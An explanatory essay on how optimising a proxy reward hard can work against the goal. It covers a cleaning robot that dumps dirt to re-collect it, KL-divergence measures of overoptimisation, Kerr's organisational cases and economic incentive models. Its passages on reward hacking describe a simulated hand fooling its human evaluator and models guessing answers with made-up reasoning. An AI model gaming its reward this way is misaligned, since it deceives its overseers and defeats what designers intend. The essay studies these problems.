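# Optimising a Proxy Reward Too Hard: Why Hard-Coded Rewards Can Produce Outcomes Contrary to the Goal

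## Goals, proxy rewards and optimisers

Many machines and organisations work by pushing up a number. Somebody decides what the number should count, and a learning algorithm or a workforce then looks for ways to raise it. The number rarely captures everything that person wanted. Researchers call it a proxy because it stands in for the real goal, which is harder to write down or measure. A proxy often works well enough when the search for a higher number is mild. When the search is strong, the number can keep rising after the outcome it stands for has stopped improving, and sometimes while that outcome gets worse. Social scientists described versions of this problem in the 1970s, including Steven Kerr in a 1975 essay on organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since collected dozens of cases from machines. The question is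 how pursuing a roughly sensible number can leave its designer worse off, by the designer's own standard, than not pursuing it at all.

### A robot that earns points for dirt

A designer who wants a clean floor might program a cleaning robot to earn one point for each unit of dirt it collects, because weighing the contents of a dust bin is easier than judging how clean a floor is. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a clever agent will carry in a load of dirt every morning and quickly clean it up. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition, the robot instead dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and collects it again. Both robots are working as programmed, because the reward depends only on the amount of dirt collected.

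A hypothetical example shows how far the reward can diverge from the goal. Suppose there are 10 units of dirt on the floor at the start of an eight-hour shift. The robot works at a steady pace and takes half an hour to clear the floor, no matter how much dirt is on it. Dumping or fetching dirt takes no time.

| What the robot does | Points earned | Average dirt on the floor during the shift |
|---|---|---|
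| Stays switched off | 0 | 10 |
| Cleans once and stops | 10 | 0.3 |
| Cleans, tips the dirt out, cleans again, all day | 160 | 5 |
| Fetches 30 more units first, then does the same | 640 | 20 |

A designer who compares only the first two rows will find the points perfectly reliable. Once the robot can tip out its bin, the highest-scoring behaviour leaves the floor dirtier than a single clean would have, and once it can also fetch dirt, that score comes from leaving the floor dirtier than it was at the start.

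The last column measures the goal, also called the true reward. This is what the designer wants, written as a score that the optimiser never has in full. Here, less dirt means a better score. The points are the proxy reward. An optimiser is any process that searches for a high score, such as a learning algorithm, a planning program or a person choosing the best of several drafts. Reward hacking is when a system scores well on the proxy through behaviour that the designer did not intend. It is also called specification gaming, as in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020).

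The remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, is in some state (bin full, floor clean), takes an action and receives a number. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, so each row of the table describes the result of a policy. The agent learns by trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more total reward over the long run. Tipping out the bin earns the robot nothing immediately, so an agent that counted only the next reward would have no reason to do it. An agent that counts later rewards does have a reason, because a dirty floor is worth 10 points to it.

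A proxy can differ from the goal without doing any harm. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the goal ranks outcomes. Giving the robot two points per unit doubles every score in the table but keeps the order the same. Rewarding it for dirt collected, when the goal depends on dirt remaining, changes the ranking as soon as tipping becomes possible.

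The textbook's remedy is to reward a clean floor directly, with one point for each clean square at each time step and perhaps a penalty for electricity and noise. More generally, *Intelligent Agents* advises designers to score what they want in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. The robot then gains nothing by tipping dirt back onto the floor. However, a robot that does a mediocre job all day can earn the same average score as one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks, and the household may well care which one it gets.

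### Rewards written by hand and rewards learned from people

The points for dirt are a hard-coded reward: the designer wrote the rule by hand and it stays fixed. The main alternative is a reward model. People look at pairs of outputs, say two films of the robot at work or two replies from a chatbot, and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and its prediction then serves as the score. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

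P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split.

Learning a reward model from human judgements is attractive because people can often recognise a good outcome that they could not have specified in advance, as Krakovna and colleagues observe. They also describe a failure in which a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator. A learned reward model is therefore a proxy too. It tends to go wrong where the human judgements were mistaken or where it generalises badly from them, whereas a hand-written rule tends to go wrong in situations the designer did not think of.

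Developers still routinely use hard-coded rewards, including to train language models on mathematics and programming. With these "verifiable rewards", a program checks the final answer or runs automatic tests on the code, and gives the reward if the check succeeds. The checks are narrow, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model derived it or guessed it and made up the reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that people nevertheless often assume such checks are immune to reward hacking because they are objective.

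### Measuring how hard an optimiser has searched

A faulty proxy that is harmless under a weak search can be ruinous under a strong one, so researchers need a way to measure optimisation pressure, meaning how far the search has moved behaviour from where it began. The simplest search to analyse is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the starting policy, scores them with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 there is no optimisation pressure. Suppose an untrained robot, acting partly at random, finds the tipping trick in one shift out of every 1,000 on average and never finds anything that scores higher. With n = 1,000, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one shift contains the trick, in which case best-of-n selects it.

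The number n has no meaning for a system that learns by gradual training. For a common scale researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. It is zero when nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* considers drawing outputs until one falls in some chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's original probability, so accepting only outputs from the best thousandth gives a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

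Best-of-n does something close to this with the top 1/n of outputs, which suggests log n. The usual formula is slightly smaller:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by replacing each output with its rank under the proxy, a fraction u between 0 and 1. A random output is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has a rank below u only if all n outputs do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is the formula, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

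*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, which much of the literature had missed. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. However large n becomes, selection can at most produce the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every individual output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Long replies from a language model should usually meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers do not.

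In reinforcement learning the divergence builds up step by step, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update left behind. Gao and colleagues found that it rose throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps when they applied no restraint. A common restraint is to subtract a penalty, so that the algorithm maximises

average proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

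where β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy.

KL divergence is a decent measure of how much a policy has been optimised within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the goal and to damage it. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the goal, and this drift still counts towards the KL divergence. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another possible measure, and the two methods looked more alike when compared that way.

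Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where performance on the goal starts to fall. In the settings OpenAI had studied by 2022, such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the decline began. That figure is specific to particular models and reward models, so it does not establish a safe limit.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Wiener

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 the relationship had often broken down, most badly for the targeted measures. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".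 His later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line". Most people now quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell, in a paper that grew out of a 1974 seminar, had argued more broadly that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Strictly read, Goodhart's law is only that the measure stops being informative. Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured also suffers, which is closer to the case of the robot that fetches dirt.

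Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had applied the worry to machines some fifteen years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months before. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game with badly chosen rules and wins on points, but the nation does not survive. He wrote that we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is ...". People often quote this warning without its condition, which is that the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in before the damage is done. That condition is not met when a household checks on its robot after an hour and can switch it off.

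### The argument in four premises

The case that optimising a proxy hard leads to outcomes contrary to the goal rests on four claims:

1. The reward is incomplete. It leaves out, or weighs wrongly, something the designer cares about.
2. The optimiser takes the reward as exact. A higher score counts as a better outcome, with no allowance for mistakes in the rule.
3. A strong search reaches cases where proxy and goal part, because some of those cases score higher than anything the designer had in mind.
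4. In those cases the goal is damaged, not merely missed.

Hardly anyone disputes that rewards are incomplete, but an incomplete reward can still rank every available option correctly, as the points do for a robot that cannot empty its own bin.

The textbook's rational agent takes the reward as exact by definition, because it selects whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure. Whether a trained neural network does the same is an empirical question. Training adjusts the network according to the reward, but the finished system does not necessarily pursue reward.

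Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good search algorithm might find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer intended. This can happen only if the specification has a loophole.

Of the four claims, damage to the goal is the one least supported by the others. The robot that tips out its bin satisfies the other three, yet the floor is still cleaner on average than it would be with the robot switched off. Only the robot that fetches dirt leaves the floor dirtier than it would be with no robot running. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the effect as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". An argument that further optimisation is harmful has to show more than that it is ineffective.

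## Kerr's essay: rewarding one behaviour while hoping for another

Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1975 and revised it under the same title twenty years later (Kerr, 1995). Both versions begin with the familiar observation that people and animals find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Kerr argued that many organisations reward the behaviour that "the rewarder is trying to discourage" and do not reward the behaviour the rewarder wants. His cases therefore have to show that the reward damages the goal, not just that it measures the goal incompletely.

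### Orphanages, job placements and insurance claims

An orphanage exists to place children in good homes. In his 1975 essay, Kerr pointed out that the number of children an orphanage houses often largely determines its budget, the size of the director's staff and the director's prestige in the town and at annual conventions. Each adoption slightly reduces all three. Kerr thought this helped to explain why some orphanages had adoption rules that few couples could meet. Applicants might have to share the child's religion, earn a minimum income and offer the child a private room. Kerr conceded that the law required some of these rules.

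Rewarding placements instead also causes problems. Counsellors in state vocational rehabilitation, who find work for disabled people, got credit for each person they placed in any job for 60 days or more. A counsellor could put a client into a job for which the client had little interest or aptitude, wait two months, and then "rehabilitate" the same client into another. Four such jobs in eight months earned four times as much credit as one lasting job. The cleaning robot that tips out dirt so it can collect it again exploits its reward in the same way. Counsellors also admitted competing for the more skilled clients and passing over people with severe disabilities.

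The most detailed case is the health claims division of a large insurance company in the eastern United States. The firm wanted accurate payments and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained loudly about underpayments but kept quiet about overpayments. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" They often could not tell from the doctor's statement which of two operations the surgeon had performed, and writing to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims they paid within two days, which the firm also measured.

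The same firm gave annual raises of 5 per cent to "outstanding" workers (at most two in each section), 4 per cent to nearly everyone else and 3 per cent to the grossly negligent, so hard work could add one percentage point to a typical clerk's raise. However, a worker who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole raise. The firm counted each absence once, however many days it lasted, so a worker who was already on a second absence, and likely to need a third, could protect the raise by staying at home until the first was more than six months old. Staying at home was no hardship for employees with 20 years' service, who received 90 per cent of their salary, tax-free, as sickness benefit.

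The orphanage and the absence rule fit the thesis as Kerr worded it. The director gains by keeping children whom the orphanage exists to place, and a rule against absence makes some absences longer. The other two cases fit less well. Some 60-day placements presumably led to good jobs, and the clerks' measure did penalise underpayment, though it ignored overpayment. Another of the essay's well-known examples, the professors whom universities reward for publishing while society hopes that they will teach, fits even less well, because nobody is trying to discourage research. The reward leaves out teaching, and omitting something valuable is a much more common fault than rewarding behaviour one wants to discourage.

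### The survey of a manufacturer

The 1975 essay also reported survey data from a Midwestern manufacturer of industrial goods, where managers had complained of conformity and excessive caution among their staff. Kerr gave a questionnaire to everyone at work on the day of the survey, at plants and offices in the United States and Canada. It asked respondents to rate, from one to seven, how much approval or disapproval an employee could expect for various actions. Respondents gave no names, and Kerr collected the forms himself so that nobody from the company handled them.

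In Division A, 37 per cent of employees in the lowest job grades expected approval for being a "yes man", while nobody in the highest grades did. Kerr thought that management was getting the behaviour its subordinates believed it rewarded, and that the people at the top could not see this because they saw the rewards differently.

The figures support a weaker claim. Even in the lowest grades, most people did not expect approval for being a yes man. The questionnaire recorded what employees believed would please their superiors, and the essay did not compare those beliefs with records of who received raises or promotions, or how anyone behaved. It also gave no comparable figures from other companies, so readers cannot tell whether 37 per cent is high. The survey was a late addition. In a postscript to the revised version, Kerr recalls adding some of "the great academic cure-all, data" as part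 of a compromise after reviewers disliked the manuscript's tone.

### Four causes and a remedy

Kerr proposed four reasons why such reward systems are so common. Managers like simple numerical standards, which may work in highly predictable parts of an organisation, but elsewhere people tend to pursue the standard instead of the goal. Managers also overemphasise what is easy to see, such as published papers over good teaching or, in basketball, baskets over the passes that led to them. Some managers are hypocrites who are already getting the behaviour they want. Sometimes a concern for fairness or morality rules out the most efficient reward.

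The essay illustrates the concern for fairness by comparing two wars. An American soldier in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so he had a selfish reason to help win it. A soldier in Vietnam went home when his tour of duty ended, whatever happened in the war. Keeping troops in Vietnam until victory might have restored that incentive, but the fixed tour spread the danger over more people.

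Kerr's 1975 essay considered hiring only people who already shared the organisation's goals, or training people until they did, but doubted that either would be enough. It recommended changing the rewards. Managers were advised to start by finding out which behaviour the current system rewards, and to expect to be surprised by what they found.

The 1995 version dropped the orphanage, the counsellors and the survey figures. Its new cases included the United States government's reward for whistleblowers of up to 30 per cent of the sum involved in a fraud, which gives an employee a reason to let the fraud grow before reporting it. Another case came from the *Miami Herald*. In Broward County, Florida, three court-appointed experts examined each elderly or disabled person whose competence was in question. Psychiatrists received $325 if they judged the person incapacitated and $125 if they did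 not. The person's court-appointed lawyer received $325 for losing the case and $175 for winning it. Of 598 cases begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity.

One of the changes seems to be a mistake. In 1975 Kerr wrote that the insurer's flat merit raises partly neutralised the pressure to overpay claims, because clerks with so little to gain ignored the informal rule. In the revised text, the raises made the situation "even worse", but the explanation is still that employees tended to ignore the rule.

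### Objections to the essay

Kerr picked cases of failure by hand, so the essay cannot show how often rewards fail. Most of the cases also lack comparison groups. Broward's rate of 95 per cent might have been high even with equal fees, because relatives and officials usually start such proceedings when they already have grounds for concern. A county that paid the same for either verdict would have made a useful comparison. The two wars differed in far more than the rule for going home.

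Kerr's third cause, hypocrisy, makes the thesis hard to test. If managers who deplore flattery secretly enjoy it, the reward is working and only the stated goal is false. In the 1975 essay, Kerr suspected this of the manufacturer whose staff he had surveyed. He later gave the example of elected judges, who promise to be tough on crime while defence lawyers largely fund their campaigns. Any apparent instance of the folly could be hypocrisy instead, unless there is evidence of what the rewarder wanted beyond what the rewarder said. Intent is usually easier to establish with a designed machine, because the designer can look at what it did and say whether that was the goal.

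An organisation may also have no single goal for its rewards to match. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994), the most direct reply to Kerr, argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A police force may describe itself as a crime-fighting body while much of its useful work resembles social work, and rewarding only the official activity would harm both the force and the public. A government cleaning up Eastern Europe in the 1990s might sensibly support a heavily polluting factory for a while. Boettger and Greer would rather train people to handle inconsistent demands than hold the organisation responsible for removing them. The police example weakens Kerr's argument less than it appears to, because the fault lies in the official statement of the goal. But it does show that aligning rewards with a stated goal can cause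 harm.

Rewarding everything that matters can also fail. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simulated organisations whose members pursued many weakly correlated goals. Members who received the full list stopped making changes, because almost every change they considered made some goal worse. When they received only part of the list, they started making changes again, and the organisation did better on the full set. This happened whether everyone worked on one goal, each department had a different one, or the goal changed over time. The result assumes that people cannot trade a loss on one goal against a gain on another. A program that adds its goals into one weighted score makes that trade automatically, so it would not get stuck in this way, but any mistake in the weights would affect its choices.

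The objection most relevant to machines is that formal pay is only one influence on what people do. Kerr accepted that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about doing the job well, whatever the rewards, but replied that in such cases the rewarder "is not causing" the good behaviour and is "only a fortunate bystander". That is fair as a point about who deserves the credit, but it can mislead as advice, because a manager who treats other people's conscientiousness as luck may not notice when a new bonus destroys it. Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, complained that research on accounting and control had since reduced the reward system to incentive pay and stopped examining the other ways companies shape behaviour. Drawing on work in economics and psychology, Manzoni suggested that intense efforts to align incentives may be self-fulfilling, and so counter-productive.

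### A measure that points away from the goal

Economists took some time to put Kerr's idea into equations. They used a standard model of incentives, in which a firm paid a worker according to output that was partly random, to study how much risk the worker should bear. Apart from wages, the firm cared only about output. Gibbons (2001) wrote in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that this model "cannot even express Kerr's title", since a firm cannot reward one thing while hoping for another when the measure is also the goal.

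Gibbons sets out a small model that can. A worker divides effort between two tasks, in amounts a₁ and a₂. Leaving out the noise:

goal = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

pay = salary + b × measure

A unit of effort on the first task adds f₁ to the goal and g₁ to the measure, and a unit on the second adds f₂ and g₂. The bonus rate is b. Effort is unpleasant, which lowers the worker's payoff by ½a₁² + ½a₂².

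One more unit of effort on the first task brings the worker b·g₁ in pay and costs a₁, so the worker stops where the two are equal. The same holds for the second task. Effort is therefore b·g₁ on one task and b·g₂ on the other, and f plays no part in it. Substituting these amounts into the goal gives

goal = b × (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) = b × (f·g)

The dot product f·g is positive when the efforts that raise the measure broadly advance the goal too, and negative when they broadly work against it. Its sign therefore determines whether paying more helps.

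Suppose both tasks matter equally, so f = (1, 1), and the measure counts only the first, so g = (1, 0). Then f·g is 1. The worker does b units of the first task and none of the second, and the goal rises by b. As in the professors' case, the reward misses half of the job but still does some good. Now let g = (1, −1.5), so the measure also rises when the worker does harm on the second task. Then f·g is −0.5. The worker does b units of the first task and 1.5b units of harm on the second, so the goal falls by half a unit for every unit of bonus, a worse result than under a flat salary.

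Repair shops at the retailer Sears come close to the harmful case. Until 1992, Sears paid its mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics could raise that profit by working well or by recommending unnecessary repairs, and enough of them misled customers that California officials prepared to close the repair business across the state. Gibbons also describes division managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm.

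Once the cost of the worker's effort counts too, the best bonus rate is

b* = (f·g) / |g|² = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. For g = (1, 0) the best rate is 1. At twice that rate the worker's extra effort costs as much as it produces, and beyond it the two parties together would have done better with no bonus, although the goal itself is still rising. For g = (1, −1.5) the best rate is slightly negative, which would mean paying people for low scores. Anyone can produce a low score without trying, so in practice the best bonus is zero.

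The cosine measures how well a proxy is aligned with the goal. The economist George Baker developed this approach. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion, which is the misalignment, and its risk, which comes from noise. Choosing a measure because it correlates well with the goal can fail, as Gibbons explains, following an earlier version of Baker's work. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but paying managers based on earnings still gives them a reason to neglect the long-term work that only the share price reflects.

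In this model, progress towards the goal changes linearly with the bonus, so a measure that helps at a low rate helps at every rate. To explain overoptimisation, where a proxy works at first and does damage later, the model needs a further assumption, such as a change in what extra effort achieves.

### Tasks that compete for effort

Gibbons's example assumes that work on one task does not make the other harder. This is false for most jobs, if only because working hours are limited. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), who introduced the approach in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, focus on this competition between tasks. Their running example is the dispute over paying teachers by test results. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, which teachers on a flat salary also encourage because people will do some good work without extra pay.

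A teacher who gets no bonus for teaching pupils to think keeps doing so until one more unit would be a burden. Suppose that each extra unit of effort on basic skills makes the other task more burdensome by an amount C₁₂, and that each unit cut from the other task relieves the burden by C₂₂. The teacher then cuts C₁₂/C₂₂ units of thinking skills for every unit added to basic skills. If the two kinds of teaching are worth B₁ and B₂ per unit, the bonus does harm when

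B₁ < B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

When both kinds of work are worth the same, as with f = (1, 1), this happens whenever C₁₂ is greater than C₂₂. The harm comes from losing the good work that the teacher used to do unasked. The measure is still g = (1, 0), which looked harmless before. It contains no false information about the second task and doesn't reward damaging it.

In a made-up example to show the size of the effect, the teacher starts with one unit of basic skills and three of thinking skills, and each added unit of basic skills displaces 1.5 units of thinking skills.

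| Bonus per unit of basic skills | Effort on basic skills | Effort on thinking skills | Goal (the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5.25 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The teacher's personal cost in this example is 1.625a₁² + 1.5a₁a₂ + 0.5a₂² − 7.75a₁ − 4.5a₂, where the negative terms represent the satisfaction of teaching. The goal stops falling once the teacher has stopped teaching thinking skills entirely. After that, a larger bonus can only increase the teaching of basic skills, and a large enough bonus returns the goal to its starting level.

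The recovery depends on one task being able to make up for the other, and in many jobs it cannot. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can easily measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If an hour spent on either is equally tiring, any bonus for speed will lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing quickly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract is then a fixed fee, even if the builder does not mind financial risk and the measure of speed is perfectly accurate. This seems to match what people do. Penalties for lateness are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but surprisingly rare in home renovation.

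How well a measure is aligned therefore depends on the person as well as on the measure and the goal. The same test could be a sound basis for paying one teacher but a bad one for paying another who had been doing more unmeasured work that the bonus could drive out. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) generalised the alignment index to tasks that interact and found that the original version held only in its own setting.

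*Misaligned Agents* (2026), a working paper on managers who divide resources between two activities, warns against adding a second bonus for the neglected task. It argues that stronger pay for the poorly measured activity would make gaming and misallocation worse, because that activity's measure is easier to raise without doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest remedies that don't change the measures. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on a fixed wage, or can restrict the other activities that compete for a worker's time.

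Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite fast-food chains as evidence. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the manager of a near-identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus. A franchisee owns the business and so loses money if its reputation or equipment deteriorates, whereas a salaried manager with a big sales bonus would not. The pattern fits the theory, but it shows only that firms avoid strong incentives where the theory predicts harm, and they may do so for other reasons.

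### Evidence from job centres and schools

More direct evidence comes from programmes in which researchers could compare the measure with something closer to the goal. One was the main US job-training programme of the 1980s and 1990s, set up under the Job Training Partnership Act. The law set aside 6 per cent of the money for purposes that included rewarding local agencies that did well. One measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency closed their file, which it could do up to 90 days after training ended. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) found that agencies timed the closures to increase their awards, and concluded that this harmed the programme's real work.

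In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith (2002) examined whether the measures had tracked the goal. An experiment at 16 of the agencies had randomly admitted some of about 20,000 applicants and turned others away, so they could measure how much the training added to people's earnings. The short-term measures were only weakly related to the long-term gains, and sometimes negatively related. A trainee who finds a job quickly might have found it without the training. This is good evidence that the proxy was badly aligned, and it quantifies the complaint about Kerr's counsellors, but it does not show that trainees would have been better off with no programme.

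The best-known study of cheating looked at Chicago's schools. In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and holding back pupils who failed. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched the answer sheets for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils had the same improbable run of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives had a large effect on the rate. When the city retested more than a hundred classrooms in 2002, scores in the suspect classrooms dropped sharply.

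Cheating of this kind makes the scores less accurate, and it probably hurts pupils who needed help and did not get it. But most classrooms showed no sign of cheating, so the cheating alone does not show whether the policy as a whole did harm. Jacob later found that scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply after 1996, and that teachers shifted away from subjects with less at stake, such as science and social studies. Holmstrom and Milgrom had predicted this displacement. Whether it left Chicago's children worse off depends on how much a gain in reading is worth relative to a loss in science, which the test scores do not measure.

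Incentive pay sometimes works. When the American company Safelite switched its windscreen fitters from hourly wages to a payment for each windscreen, output per worker rose by 44 per cent, according to Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000). About half of the rise came from the same people working harder, and much of the rest from faster workers joining and staying. Fitters had to redo bad work unpaid, so the scheme covered quality as well. Gibbons calls the case an exception that proves Kerr's rule, because few jobs are so narrow or so easy to check. The case is also consistent with Kerr's remark that simple numerical standards can succeed in predictable work.

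### From employees to machines

The arithmetic of measures and goals applies to machines almost unchanged. Suppose an agent's behaviour varies randomly around an average (a₁, a₂), with a variance of one in each direction, and training moves only this average, which starts at zero. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then exactly ½a₁² + ½a₂², the same expression as the worker's cost of effort. An algorithm that maximises the average measure minus β times the KL divergence moves the average to g/β. Lowering the penalty β has the same effect as raising the bonus, and the sign of f·g again determines whether the goal gains or loses. Tasks also compete, as they do for the worker, wherever a machine has limited time, energy or material. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who cite this literature, base their model of misaligned AI on limited resources.

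Unlike a system trained on a hard-coded reward, the people in Kerr's examples have aims that existed before the reward did. The director wants prestige and the soldier wants to get home, and these wishes make the reward system go wrong. But employees also do much good work that nobody pays for because of their own aims, which is why the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example taught pupils to think even when paid a flat salary. An employer can even use those aims to correct a skewed measure. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a company which can measure profit well but social impact badly may do best to appoint a manager biased towards impact. The bias offsets the bonus's incentive to favour profit, so the company can reward profit strongly without distorting how the manager divides resources.

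A robot that learns only from points for dirt has no separate preference for clean floors to weigh against those points. A bonus gives an employee a reason to behave differently only while it lasts, and when Sears abolished its commission plan, the mechanics still knew what an honest repair was. Training, however, changes the robot's policy itself, so the robot keeps tipping out its bin if the designer simply switches the reward off afterwards.

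## What counts as an outcome contrary to the goal

Both cleaning robots exploit their points, but only the one that fetches extra dirt is worse than having no robot. Accounts of reward hacking often treat such cases alike, which makes it hard to tell whether optimising a proxy wasted the designer's time or made the designer lose something they already had.

### Three results and a baseline

Suppose a designer can score the finished system on the goal, and write G for that score. The designer can then compare the result with the best attainable and with doing nothing:

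shortfall: G(doing nothing) < G(result) < G(best attainable)

useless result: G(result) ≈ G(doing nothing)

contrary outcome: G(result) < G(doing nothing)

An outcome is contrary to the goal if the designer would have come closer to the goal by leaving the optimiser switched off. A result that only falls short doesn't count, and a household may be content with a cleaning robot that misses the corners. Almost everything people build falls short in some way, so a shortfall is weak evidence against a proxy. A useless result wastes the resources used for optimisation, but it isn't contrary to the goal either.

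"Doing nothing" could mean the starting state, an untrained policy, or the same system before further optimisation, and an outcome can be better than one of these but worse than another. The robot that tips out its bin all day still halves the average dirt on the floor compared with no robot. But if the same robot had previously learned only to clean, further training has made the floor about 17 times as dirty. Overoptimisation is this kind of decline from the system's own earlier performance, so a badly overoptimised system can still be well worth having.

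*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the performance of a randomly initialised neural network as "useless but benign". For an agent in a video game, acting at random usually achieves about as much as standing still, so it hardly matters which one a researcher uses as the baseline. The choice matters more for a language model, because training on a reward usually starts from a model that already writes fluent text, and optimisation can make that model less useful.

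Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a baseline into the definition of reward hacking itself. They start from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. Their definition has two conditions:

1. Over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, the proxy and the goal have a positive correlation.
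2. The policy that maximises the proxy scores lower on the goal than the base policy does.

The correlation condition excludes rewards that were never sensible stand-ins for the goal. If someone rewards a system for the exact opposite of the goal, the system will do badly on the goal, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call that reward hacking. The comparison with the base policy supplies a threshold, which they found mostly missing from earlier work. A language model that ends up writing mediocre but not obviously bad text has fallen short of the best attainable result, but they doubt that this should count as reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same test and notes that it is less strict than the test by Joar Skalse and co-authors, which treats a proxy as hackable if any change of policy could raise the proxy reward while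 lowering performance on the goal.

One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which is reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. The base policy imitates a human driver. If the optimised cars lengthen everyone's commute by a tenth, the outcome is contrary to the goal because commutes are worse than under human driving. The same outcome would count as a great success if the base policy left every car in the garage, because people would now get to work. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the base policy, and a developer who picks a weak one can make nearly any system look acceptable. Using whatever people would otherwise have done seems the most honest choice, though it requires knowing what that is.

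### The catalogues

Most of the well-known machine cases come from two collections. Neither uses a baseline.

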